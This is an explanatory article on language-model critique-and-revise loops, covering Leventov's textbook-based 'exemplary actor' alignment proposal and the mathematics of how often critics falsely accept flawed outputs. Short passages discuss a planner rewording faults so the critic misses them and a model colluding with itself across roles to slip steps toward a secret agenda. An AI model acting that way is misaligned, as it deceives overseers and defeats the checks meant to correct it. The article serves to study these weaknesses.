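# Using language-model self-critique and iterative refinement to bring plans and predictions into line with a given theory

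## How a critique-and-revise loop works

In a critique-and-revise loop, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) writes a draft, looks for faults in it and rewrites it, then repeats the critique and revision until it meets a stopping rule. People use such loops to polish code and dialogue, and can also use them to bring a plan or prediction into line with a theory. A theory here means a body of statements that the text has to follow, such as the rules of a game, a news article or a physics textbook. The user puts the theory in the model's context (the text available to the model as it writes) and asks for objections based on that theory.

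An output conforms to a theory when the theory permits or implies every step and claim in it. Any other step or claim is unjustified content, whether or not it is true. The loop changes only the text, not the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. For this reason, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, calls this kind of method inference refinement.

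### Generator, critic and editor

The loop has three roles. A generator writes the first draft, a critic finds its faults, and an editor rewrites it to deal with them. One model can fill all three, and then only the prompt changes from role to role. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the procedure down in a few lines. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the task, and $\|$ the joining of texts end to end. Then

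$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$
$$f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$
$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, f_t)$$

where $y_t$ is draft number $t$, $f_t$ is the criticism of it, and each $p$ is a prompt with a few worked examples. The editor sees every earlier draft and every earlier criticism, in the hope that it will not repeat old mistakes. These formulas have no separate place for a theory. To aim the loop at a theory $T$, one adds $T$ to the critic's input, so that $f_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, T \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$, and usually to the other two prompts as well.

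*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, applies this loop to planning problems. The critique is "intrinsic" because the model that wrote the draft also criticises it, with no outside feedback. The critic prompt lists every permitted action and instructs the model to go through the plan one action at a time, copying out the action's conditions, checking them, and writing down the resulting state of the world. The critique must end with one of three set phrases, stating that the plan is correct, that it is wrong, or that the goal is not reached. The model writes the first plan and every revision from the same planning prompt, which grows as failed plans and their critiques are added.

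The loop needs a stopping rule. Madaan and colleagues let the critic end it and allowed at most four rounds. Bohnet and colleagues stopped when the critique judged the plan correct, or after ten rounds, in which case the loop returned the latest plan even though the critic had just rejected it. In some runs they used the majority verdict of five independent critiques. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists convergence, where the loop ends once the quality of the output has settled. The extreme case is a fixed point, a text that the loop returns unchanged. Any of these rules can end the loop while the text still violates the theory.

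The method is only a few years old. In June 2022 Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise some aspect of a text, criticise the summary and rewrite it. In their printed example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revision names Minecraft. They mainly wanted to help human checkers, who found about 50% more faults when they had the model's critiques, but the larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries. The small ones could not. In December 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, in *Constitutional AI*, had an Anthropic model criticise and revise its answers against written principles to produce training data. Self-Refine followed in March 2023 and used prompts alone, without training; across seven tasks it raised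 scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The same month Shinn, Berman and colleagues, in *Reflexion*, divided the work among an actor, an evaluator and a third model that turns a bare "fail" into written advice for the next attempt. The actor keeps the last few pieces of advice in memory and tries again until the evaluator passes the result. The evaluator was sometimes a language model and sometimes a hand-written rule or a comparison with the known answer, so Reflexion is only sometimes self-critique in the intrinsic sense. Shinn and colleagues said that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

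### Four forms of theory

How much a critic can settle depends a good deal on the sort of theory it has to work with.

A formal domain model lists the possible actions and specifies exactly when each one is legal. A program called an exact checker can therefore determine whether a plan conforms to the model. Written principles, like those in Constitutional AI, describe in ordinary words what an answer should avoid or prefer, so interpreting them takes more judgement. Anything they do not rule out is allowed.

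When a critic checks claims against a source text, a claim fails unless the source supports it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) follows a common division of the failures into claims that contradict the source and claims that add to it. The additions can look plausible on their own. Checking against a scientific textbook is harder because the textbook rarely mentions the case at hand. It supplies general laws, which the critic has to combine with the facts of the situation, and usually with some simplifying assumptions, before it can tell whether a claim follows. The most ambitious proposal for these loops would check a plan against many textbooks, one after another.

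A theory can be formal without special notation. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave a model the rules of a block-stacking puzzle in plain English, and those rules settle every case just as they would in formal notation. *ARBOR* (2026) still uses the same sentences.

### A plan in Blocksworld

That puzzle is Blocksworld, an old toy problem in artificial intelligence. There are some blocks, a table, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. Four actions are available:

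| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

Researchers usually write such rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 as a common notation for planning software. A PDDL domain specifies each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what becomes true or false afterwards), and a PDDL problem adds the objects, the starting state and the goal.

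Bohnet and colleagues print a complete run on a problem with five blocks. At the start, b5 sits on b2, b2 on b1, and b1 on b4, with b3 alone on the table. The goal is to have b3 on b2, b2 on b5, and b1 on b4. (The last of these is already true.) Here is the first draft as far as its first illegal move, next to the plan that the critic finally approved:

| Step | First draft | Approved plan |
|---|---|---|
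| 1 | Unstack b5 from b2 | Unstack b5 from b2 |
| 2 | Put down b5 | Put down b5 |
| 3 | Unstack b2 from b1 | Unstack b2 from b1 |
| 4 | Put down b2 | Stack b2 on b5 |
| 5 | Pick up b3 | Pick up b3 |
| 6 | Stack b3 on b2 | Stack b3 on b2 |
| 7 | Pick up b5 | Unstack b1 from b4 |
| 8 | Stack b5 on b3 | Stack b1 on b4 |
| 9 | Pick up b2 (illegal) | |

The critic checks the draft move by move and accepts the first eight. It correctly rejects step 9 because b2 is not clear, since step 6 put b3 on top of it. It also wrongly lists b2 as not on the table, though step 4 put it there and it has not moved. This error does not change the verdict, because one unmet precondition is enough to make the move invalid.

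Getting from there to a legal plan took three revisions. The first lifted b3 out of the way when b5 was already on top of it. The second stacked b2 directly onto b5 and b3 onto b2, which reaches the goal in six moves, but then picked up b1, which was not on the table. That mistake had been at step 11 since the first draft, but the critic hadn't reached it because it stopped at the first fault it found. The third revision, which the critic approved, replaced the illegal pick-up with a legal unstacking, so the hand lifts b1 off b4 and puts it straight back. These moves are unnecessary, but the rules allow them.

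At the end of this run, the plan printed just before the final check is identical to the illegal first draft, but the check goes through the eight legal moves in the right-hand column. Perhaps someone pasted the wrong listing into the appendix. If not, the critic checked a plan it had not received, and the loop ended by returning an illegal plan. That would be a false acceptance, a critic's approval of an output that breaks the theory. To catch such cases, Bohnet and colleagues ran an exact checker called VAL on the final plans, outside the loop.

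### A prediction about a price

The next example is a prediction from a very small economic theory. At a price of $P$, buyers want $100 - 2P$ sacks of coffee and growers offer $10 + P$, other things being equal. The price settles where the two amounts match, so $100 - 2P = 10 + P$ and $P = 30$. Then a frost reduces what growers can offer by 15 sacks at every price. The new balance is $100 - 2P = -5 + P$, which gives $P = 35$.

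Suppose the model's draft predicts that the price will rise from 30 to 35 and that shoppers will start panic buying. The critic can derive the price rise from the two equations but not the panic buying, because demand in this theory depends only on price, and neither equation describes how shoppers react to news of a frost. The critic objects to the panic-buying claim and the editor deletes it, leaving a prediction that conforms to the theory.

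But shoppers may really panic. If they want 15 more sacks than before at every price, then $115 - 2P = -5 + P$, and the price rises to 40. In that case, the editor deleted a true claim, and the remaining forecast is too low by 5. The loop followed its user's instructions, but in doing so it removed the only information that would have warned of the error.

Deleting the panic buying also differs from correcting a wrong sum. If the draft had put the new price at 33, the theory would contradict it. The theory doesn't contradict the panic buying, because the proviso "other things being equal" allows for a change in demand without predicting one. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction precisely for question answering, where a reference answer $R$ plays the part of the theory. In its notation, $R \models c$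 means that $R$ gives sufficient evidence for a claim $c$. An answer is unfaithful to $R$ if it contains any claim with $R \not\models c$. It is factually incorrect only if $R$ contradicts one of its claims or one of its specific claims is untrue. The two tests give different results for a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from $R$, as in the panic-buying case.

Which test a model applies depends heavily on its instructions. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven models as judges against human annotators who were marking answers for truth. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more closely with the humans when its prompt asked about factual correctness than when it asked about faithfulness to the reference. A critic asked only to find "errors" might therefore accept the panic buying, because people do behave like that.

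True but unsupported content is common, or at least it was in older systems. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined every name, date and number in 800 news summaries by a model called BART. Leaving aside cases where the summary garbled something in the article, it found 862 items that the article did not support, and 441 of those were true. A strict critic would strike out all 862. For example, one summary correctly called a "Mr Juncker" European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, though neither the title nor the first name appeared in the article. The annotators counted anything they could not confirm or refute online as untrue, so the real share of true additions may be higher.

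Conversely, *HalluLens* (2025) points out that text can be consistent with its source and still be false, for instance when the facts have changed since the source was written. Revising a draft to match an out-of-date textbook won't correct what the textbook gets wrong.

### Stopping, conforming and explaining

Three questions about a critique-and-revise loop are easy to confuse: whether it has stopped, whether its output conforms to the theory, and whether the stated justification reflects what produced the output.

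Anyone can check in a log whether the critic approved an answer, but approval is weak evidence that the answer is correct, and how weak depends on the critic. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own answers to maths problems, the feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, but only about 75% of the answers were correct. It therefore approved a wrong answer on at least 19 of every 100 problems. The loop stopped on almost every problem, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.0%.

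Whether a text conforms to a theory does not depend on how the text was produced. A Blocksworld plan made by rolling dice conforms if every move is legal and the blocks end up where they should. A justification, however, can follow from the theory and still be unfaithful, meaning that it omits or misstates what actually produced the claim. Suppose the final version of the coffee forecast explains that the price will rise because the frost reduced supply. That argument is sound, but the model may have written "the price will rise" because news stories about frost so often continue that way, and added the argument afterwards. A reader could not detect this by checking the argument against the theory, whereas a reader who has the Blocksworld rules can catch the critic's false remark about b2.

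## The proposal to align plans by criticising them against textbooks

The most ambitious proposal for such a loop is *An LLM-based “exemplary actor”* (May 2023), by the AI safety writer Roman Leventov. It describes a system that drafts a plan for any situation a user presents, then criticises and revises the draft using a set of approved textbooks, on subjects from rationality and physics to ethics, until none of them gives grounds for another change. Leventov reported no experiments and wrote the post to improve people's understanding of the problem, expecting that a model able to run the system could also design a better one.

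The proposal uses textbooks rather than a list of goals because Leventov had argued, in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (April 2023), that a goal is only a predicted state of the world somewhere along a plan, which an agent may drop at any step. On this view, if people and AI systems share their methods of reasoning, their science and their facts, they should arrive at the same plans, and agreement on goals will mostly follow. A commenter objected that two copies of an agent, placed where there are resources for only one, will compete even though they agree about everything. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat. A plan could therefore conform to every scientific textbook and still serve one party against another, unless the ethics textbook forbids it.

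In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (May 2023), a post about the computer scientist Yann LeCun's design for AI agents, Leventov first proposed training a separate critic for each discipline. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that he still had no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinion of good physics or philosophy counted. Leventov proposed the exemplary actor in response. He wanted to use its plans to train an agent of LeCun's type, which could then plan in the same way without rereading the textbooks.

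### The algorithm

The procedure is short:

1. Give the model a description of the situation. It drafts a plan and an explanation of why the plan is the best one.
2. Load one textbook into the context beside the current plan, and ask for a critique from the standpoint of that theory.
3. Check the critique. If it is "forced" (artificial) or too slight to matter, discard it and go to the next textbook.
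4. Otherwise, have the model rewrite the plan and its explanation in the light of the critique. The new version replaces the old one.
5. After the last textbook, start another pass if any of them led to a change. If none did, return the plan and the explanation.

One model acts as generator, critic and editor, so this is largely intrinsic self-critique. The exception is any work the model can hand over to the tools Leventov also gave it, which are specialised programs (for predicting how proteins fold, for example), a calculation engine and a database of facts.

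Step 3 filters the critiques so that the procedure can stop. A model that has to produce a critique can usually find something to write, so without a filter the passes might never end. But the filter can also discard a sound objection because it looks minor. A filter that rejected every critique would end the loop after one pass and return the first draft unchanged. Even with a sensible filter, the loop might not end, because two textbooks could prompt changes that undo each other on every pass.

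Leventov expected a finished plan to take dozens of minutes, based on the 22 seconds Anthropic's Claude had needed to read *The Great Gatsby*. At that speed, reading a dozen textbooks takes 4.4 minutes even if each is no longer than the novel, so five passes take 22 minutes of reading alone. For situations that can't wait, Leventov suggested training a quick version of the model on the slow version's plans. The first step of a slow plan would almost always be to ask the people involved some questions, and their answers would change the remaining steps, so nobody would carry out the original plan in full.

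### What the proposal presupposes

The proposal assumes a very capable model. Leventov, writing two months after GPT-4's release, had in mind one at the level of "GPT-5/6", with a context that could hold hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The model must also make correct "semi-formal" inferences, meaning prose arguments as logically strict as those of analytic philosophers. Long contexts are now ordinary, but it is still an open question whether the inferences are correct.

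The textbooks would be harder to produce, because they have to contain the best available theories, and those theories have to fit together so closely that changing one would cause problems in the others. Leventov said that no such set exists. There is no satisfactory scientific theory of ethics or of consciousness, and in most of the other fields the theories are either unsatisfactory or don't fit with those in neighbouring fields. Scientists at the AI companies would have to write the missing theories with the help of the same powerful models.

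The model would then help to write the standard it has to meet. People could in principle check the new theories first. In *Scientism vs people*, Leventov was fairly optimistic about such checks, provided that the AI's work is mostly mathematics and science rather than philosophy. This is one reason for wanting ethics to become a science. In the earlier post on LeCun's design, Leventov was less hopeful about the starting point, because people do not agree on these disciplines, and thought this was perhaps the biggest problem. Even a loop that worked perfectly would pass on any mistake in the approved ethics. Leventov gives the example of a theory on which it would be morally better to replace humans with some other conscious form of life.

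Even with a good model and good textbooks, the proposal needs one more assumption, which is that the loop converges on plans that actually conform to the theories. Leventov called this "non-trivial" and said that it might fail even if all the other assumptions held. A little notation shows why. Let $C_i(y)$ mean that plan $y$ conforms to textbook $i$. Let $A_i(y)$ mean that the critic, with textbook $i$ loaded, raises no objection to $y$ that survives the filter. The loop stops at a plan $y^*$ for which $A_i(y^*)$ holds for every textbook. The user wants $C_i(y^*)$ for every textbook, which requires

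$$A_i(y^*) \Rightarrow C_i(y^*),$$

or in words, no false acceptances. Now suppose that the model makes only correct inferences. Then it never objects to something that is in order, so

$$C_i(y) \Rightarrow A_i(y).$$

The user needs the converse, because a critic that never objected to anything would satisfy this condition too. To catch every fault, the model must also find the right inference among the vast number that a textbook allows. In Blocksworld, the critic can check each move against a short list of preconditions, but a textbook on ethics or epistemology supplies no such list for a plan.

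Loading the textbooks one at a time creates a further problem, even if the critic makes no mistakes. In the coffee forecast, the claim that shoppers will start panic buying may be supported by a social psychology textbook but not by an economics one. If the critic is told to object to everything the loaded textbook doesn't support, it will remove the claim when it reaches economics. If it is told to object only to contradictions, it will keep the claim, but it will also keep every guess that none of the textbooks address, which the loop is supposed to remove. Leventov did not specify which instruction to use. Making the theories consistent with one another doesn't help, because the economics textbook still doesn't cover crowd behaviour. One solution would be for the explanation to record which textbook supports each claim, so that the critic could leave alone what another textbook justifies.

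Leventov gave two reasons for doubting that the loop would make plans conform to the theory. In the May 2023 post, he questioned whether language is adequate for the task. Criticism in words may work well for simple feedback on what someone has done, but much less well for bringing an elaborate plan into line with an elaborate theory. In a comment two months later, he cited the model's limited rationality and biases. Better models should reduce this second problem, but if words cannot convey enough of a theory, even a better reasoner will face the same limit as long as it relies on written critiques.

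Byrnes had raised a related worry about LeCun's design, in which a planner searches for plans that a trained critic scores well. A planner that searches widely enough will look for odd cases that the critic misjudges, and will treat them as clever solutions. The textbook loop searches far less widely because it revises one plan at a time, but it keeps revising until the critic reports no more faults. A revision can achieve that by fixing a fault or by rewording it so that the critic doesn't detect it. Leventov replied to Byrnes by proposing to rely more on scientific theories and to keep comparing them between people and machines, but described these measures as responses rather than solutions.

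### Alien patterns and the diligent critic

The textbooks are meant to restrain what Leventov called the model's "alien" world model. A world model is what a system has learned about how things in the world depend on one another. Human explanations, including those in textbooks, trace an event to a few causes. A large language model may have learned how so many variables act on each other that people could not follow the connections even in principle. Leventov argued that the model's explanations would then be guaranteed to be unfaithful, because no textbook-style explanation could describe what really produced the plan.

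The conclusion follows if a faithful explanation has to reflect the whole process. But an explanation that names the large influences and leaves out many tiny ones would still be useful. Omissions are a problem when they include something that determined the outcome.

Leventov did not think that an alien world model must lead to disaster. If the model diligently criticises its own reasoning, it will find the conclusions that have no scientific foundation and change them. In effect, criticism against the textbooks moves its reasoning towards theories that people understand. Leventov added that "some 'alien bias' may remain".

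How much remains of the alien patterns depends on whether they appear in the text as claims that the critic can fault using a textbook, and often they need not. Suppose a mediator asks for a plan to settle a strike, and the theories permit meeting either the union or the employer first. The model puts the union first because of some regularity in thousands of news stories, and supplies a respectable reason from a textbook on negotiation. The critic rightly approves the plan because it conforms to the theories, and a more diligent critic would do the same. Leventov noted in a footnote that patterns the loop ends up justifying stay in the plan and may be a problem in their own right. So at best the loop confines the alien patterns to choices that the theories leave open. Rationality and ethics leave a great many choices open in the handling of a strike, far more than physics does in the design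 of a bridge.

The critic may not check plans thoroughly, because it has the same world model as the generator. A connection that made a conclusion seem obvious in the draft may make it seem obvious on review. Leventov considered a deliberate version of this problem, in which the model cooperates with itself across its roles to slip steps towards a secret agenda into its plans, and doubted that it could do so coherently while having to explain everything with scientific models. This argument offers some reassurance about deliberate collusion, but it doesn't address shared blind spots, which require no coordination.

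Leventov thought that if enough bias remained, the ethics critiques might still keep the system from hurting anyone, but people would stop understanding what was happening and where civilisation was going.

### What the loop might cost, and gain

Some of the patterns that the loop removes may be useful. Leventov suggested that a language model could develop a predictive intuition for politics, persuasion, fashion or economics that no scientific theory can match, because the stories and phrases it learned from also sway people. Removing everything that the theories cannot justify would remove this intuition too.

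However, Leventov expected good theories to make predictions more accurate and better calibrated in most other fields. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Alien patterns may be right on average and still fail without warning. People put effort into good explanations because they expect them to be useful. Leventov concluded that the benefit should usually outweigh the drawbacks, with politics and persuasion as possible exceptions.

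Either the model's hunches or forecasts from theory can score better, depending on how often each is right and how much confidence each states. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose the model's hunches come with 95% confidence and are right 75% of the time. Their score is $0.75 \times 0.05^2 + 0.25 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.228$. Forecasts from theory that state 70% confidence and are right 70% of the time score $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, which is better even though they are right less often. But if the hunches are right 80% of the time, their score falls to about 0.183, better than the theory's. Leventov gave no such figures, so "usually" is a guess.

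A system might try to keep both advantages by turning its alien patterns into formal mathematics too complex for people to follow, and using that as its textbook. Leventov thought this would probably outperform the version with human textbooks in a wider range of situations, and wanted people to watch for AI systems attempting it. The plans would then conform to a theory, but this would defeat the purpose of the proposal because people could no longer understand the theory.

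Acting ethically might be the largest disadvantage. An exemplary actor would withdraw from any contest it could not win by acceptable means, which is a handicap if business and geopolitics consist largely of such contests. The underlying model is also a security risk, because it must be free to think through attacks in writing to plan against attackers, and anyone who stole it could use it without the textbooks.

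### What would count against the premises

Most of the argument rests on empirical claims, and people could test them separately:

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The critic finds every breach of a textbook | Experts plant known breaches in plans, and the critic approves some of them |
| Later revisions preserve earlier corrections | A plan that satisfied one textbook breaks it after revision for another |
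| Words can carry an elaborate theory | False acceptances stay as common when models become much better at reasoning |
| The world model is inhumanly dense | A few readable variables inside the model are enough to predict its plans |
| Alien patterns surface as unjustified claims | An irrelevant change to the situation alters the final plan, and every version passes the critic |
| Removing the patterns costs skill in politics and persuasion | Forecasts there are as good after revision as before |
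| Theory improves forecasts elsewhere | Revision with textbooks helps no more than revision without them |

The comparison in the last row matters because reconsidering a forecast might improve it regardless of what is in the context. The first row is hardest to test in ethics, where it is most important to the proposal, because experts may disagree about whether a plan conflicts with an ethics textbook.

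Two premises are not empirical in this sense. One is that the approved ethics is the right one, which is a moral claim. The other is that shared theories lead to shared goals, which is partly a claim about what goals are. The example of the two copies competing for the same resources already counts against the simplest form of that second premise.

Some evidence points away from an alien world model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that language models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. It recommends reasoning about that assistant's psychology in human terms. If this account is right, the assistant's plans may be less strange than Leventov feared. But the account concerns the character, and the machinery that produces a familiar character could still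 be dense.

The predicted loss of skill has some support. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call language models "arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available". A model that predicts how people think may well have learned things about persuasion that textbooks lack. But this doesn't show that it can forecast an election, or that revision would destroy the skill. Experiments on revised predictions, discussed later, address this more directly.

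### Replies

The post drew no comments on the AI Alignment Forum, where Leventov published it. The closest thing to a debate came in July 2023, in response to a related proposal. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Seth Herd (2023) suggested having a fresh instance of a model review each plan, using questions such as what the plan's worst side effect might be. The fresh instance was not part of the discussion that produced the plan, so that discussion can influence it only through the plan's wording. But a copy of the same model has the same training and presumably the same blind spots. Herd also suggested mixing different models, and did not consider this kind of review reliable enough on its own.

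In the comments on *Internal independent review*, Leventov objected that questions like these leave the model to rely on common sense, which would lead to bad lapses of reasoning on complex topics, so it needs whole textbooks. Leventov had played down the delay in May, but now described the overhead of loading dozens of textbooks as "pretty huge". Herd called the exemplary actor "a similar plan" but thought Leventov was underestimating the danger that a small difference between an AI system's values and ours could grow as the system reflects on them. To address this, Herd proposed making corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction from people, the system's most important goal.

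Herd's later post, *System 2 alignment*, keeps the independent reviewer and adds an optional written constitution for it to consult. Review can be brief for small decisions and thorough for important ones, which would avoid much of the work of reading every textbook for every plan. Herd also points out that the review can work to some degree even if the planner's stated reasoning is unfaithful, because another instance examines the proposed action.

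Leventov was not persuaded about corrigibility, and asked who would decide which of the system's decisions needed correcting. Developers could retrain the system every year to keep up with people's changing views, but Leventov thought the first problem was noticing the differences, because an AI system with great influence over what people think and value might narrow their values until they no longer saw anything to correct.

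## What mathematics says a loop can guarantee

Leventov's proposal assumes that repeated criticism brings a plan into line with the given theories. Nobody has proved this for theories set out in prose textbooks. For simpler loops, a short probability calculation gives how often the final text will conform, based on how reliable the critic and the editor are.

### Revising for a fixed number of rounds

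Some loops revise every draft a set number of times, regardless of the critic's verdict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe each round of such a loop with two probabilities. The keep rate, $CL$, is the probability that a correct answer stays correct after revision. The repair rate, $CS$, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. They were modelling answers to test questions, but the algebra works equally well if "correct" means "conforms to the theory".

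Let $Acc_t$ be the share of correct drafts after $t$ rounds. These are the drafts that the last round kept correct plus the ones it repaired, so

$$Acc_t = CL \cdot Acc_{t-1} + CS\,(1 - Acc_{t-1}) = (CL - CS)\,Acc_{t-1} + CS.$$

The share stops changing at the value $U$ for which $U = (CL - CS)\,U + CS$, which is

$$U = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS}.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $Acc_t - U = (CL - CS)(Acc_{t-1} - U)$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from $U$ by $CL - CS$, and after $t$ rounds

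$$Acc_t = U - (CL - CS)^t\,(U - Acc_0).$$

When $CL - CS$ lies between 0 and 1, as it did in their measurements, the distance shrinks towards zero. The starting accuracy does not appear in $U$ at all. With a keep rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.30, for example, the limit is $0.30/0.35 \approx 0.857$, and a loop can approach it from either side:

| Round | Accuracy from a start of 0.50 | Accuracy from a start of 0.95 |
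|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.883 |
| 5 | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.857 |

The same loop raises the accuracy of a weak generator and lowers that of a strong one. The texts keep changing even after accuracy levels off, because in every 100 drafts each round still breaks about 4 correct ones and repairs about 4 wrong ones. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) describes this sort of turnover, in which a model fixes a mistake in one round and introduces a different one two rounds later.

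Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out when a single round is worth running. It raises accuracy only if

$$CS > \frac{Acc}{1 - Acc}\,(1 - CL).$$

The fraction is 3 when accuracy is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. So with a keep rate of 0.95, a model that is right 95% of the time needs a repair rate above 0.95 to improve. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same dependence on starting accuracy and notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

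Scores from before and after a revision are not enough to calculate how often it repairs wrong answers or how often it breaks right ones. Reitich illustrates this with a published experiment in which one round of self-correction took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, and the round could have repaired any number of them, for a repair rate anywhere from 0 to 1, while breaking between 8 and 17 right ones.

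Yang and colleagues tested their formula on eight models and eight datasets, though not on every pairing. They estimated the two rates from one round and predicted the rest of the curve, which closely matched the results of five actual rounds. When they set the starting accuracy of one small model, Llama 3 8B, to values from 0 to 100%, its accuracy always moved towards the same limit. But their revision prompt only asked the question again, so these tests involved no written critique and no theory.

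The keep and repair rates depend strongly on the prompt, as well as on the model and the tasks. In an earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on school maths problems, where its initial accuracy was 71%. When they asked the question again, the keep rate was 0.917 and the repair rate 0.449, which gives a limit of 84%. A prompt that encouraged the model to look for errors raised the repair rate slightly, to 0.479, but cut the keep rate to 0.777. This lowers the limit to 68%, below the initial accuracy. A loop that asks for objections based on a theory uses this second kind of prompt, so its designer should measure the keep rate as well as the number of faults the critic finds.

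The recurrence also assumes that the editor sees only the latest answer and that the rates stay the same from round to round. Self-Refine breaks the first assumption by showing the editor every earlier draft and critique. Reitich tested a similar assumption in a chain of two different revision steps, using predictions based only on whether the current answer was right. The predictions were close on average, but in one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 0.13.

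An average repair rate can hide problems that the loop can never fix. Suppose again that half the drafts are correct, the keep rate is 0.95 and the average repair rate is 0.30, but the repair rate is now 0.40 on three quarters of the problems and zero on the rest, because the model doesn't know how to fix them. The first round takes accuracy from 0.50 to 0.625, as in the table, and the formula fitted to that round predicts that accuracy will approach 0.857. Instead, accuracy peaks at about 0.75 in round six and then slowly falls towards 0.667, because each round breaks a few correct answers to the unfixable problems and the model cannot repair them.

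In this example the average repair rate drops from 0.30 to 0.17 by the fifth round. Yang and colleagues saw nearly constant rates in Llama 3 8B, so the problems they gave it were probably not so sharply divided. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a sharp division for the same model, which solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

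### Redrawing until the critic approves

Many loops stop when the critic approves the text. The easiest version to analyse throws away each rejected draft and starts afresh. Suppose that drafts are independent of one another and that each is valid (it conforms to the theory) with probability $p$. The critic approves a valid draft with probability $s$ and an invalid one with probability $f$, the rate of false acceptance. In any round, the loop ends well with probability $ps$, ends badly with probability $(1-p)f$, and otherwise tries again with the same odds. The final text is therefore valid with probability

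$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

If half of all drafts are valid ($p = 0.5$), and the critic approves 98% of valid drafts ($s = 0.98$) and 20% of invalid ones ($f = 0.2$), then out of 100 first drafts it approves 49 valid ones and 10 invalid ones, and rejects 41. Redrawing those 41 produces approvals in the same ratio, as does every later round. The final share of valid drafts is therefore $49/59 \approx 0.83$.

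If there is a limit of $N$ rounds, then by Iyengar's formula the loop ends with an approved, valid text with probability

$$\frac{ps}{q}\left(1 - (1-q)^N\right), \quad q = ps + (1-p)f.$$

In the example, this probability is 0.49 after one round, 0.69 after two and 0.82 after five, and never passes 0.83. More rounds make the loop more likely to finish with an approved text, but an approved text becomes more likely to be valid only if the generator or the critic improves. For 99% of approved texts to be valid with the same generator, the critic could approve no more than about 1% of invalid drafts.

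Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in computer programming. They had models write programs until one passed the limited tests in a standard benchmark, then ran the passing programs on a much fuller set of tests. The weaker models' passing programs failed the fuller tests more often. As a result, some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When they also penalized each faulty program that passed the limited tests, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and sometimes zero, even with no penalty for computation.

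The penalty makes long searches unattractive because hard problems take more attempts. If half the problems are easy ($p = 0.9$) and half are hard ($p = 0.05$), with the same critic as before, a draft approved in the first round is valid 82% of the time. By the fifth round, almost all the easy problems have left the loop, and an approved draft is valid only about 21% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect when developers collect approved solutions as training data. With a large enough budget, the model will produce something the critic approves even for a problem it can hardly ever solve.

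Asking the critic several times may help, depending on why it makes mistakes. Bohnet and colleagues had five critiques vote in some of their runs. If each critique has an independent 20% chance of missing the fault, a majority of five will approve only about 6% of invalid drafts, and the ceiling rises from 0.83 to about 0.95. But if the critic always misses the fault in one invalid draft out of five and catches it in the rest, the five votes will agree and the ceiling will stay at 0.83. Voting can also lower the ceiling. Suppose the critic misses the fault two times out of three in 30% of invalid drafts, and always catches it in the others. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but with enough votes the majority will approve all of that 30%, and the ceiling falls to 0.77.

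Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Language-model judges met this condition on a set of maths problems but not on a set of science questions. On the maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

### When critic and generator share a mistake

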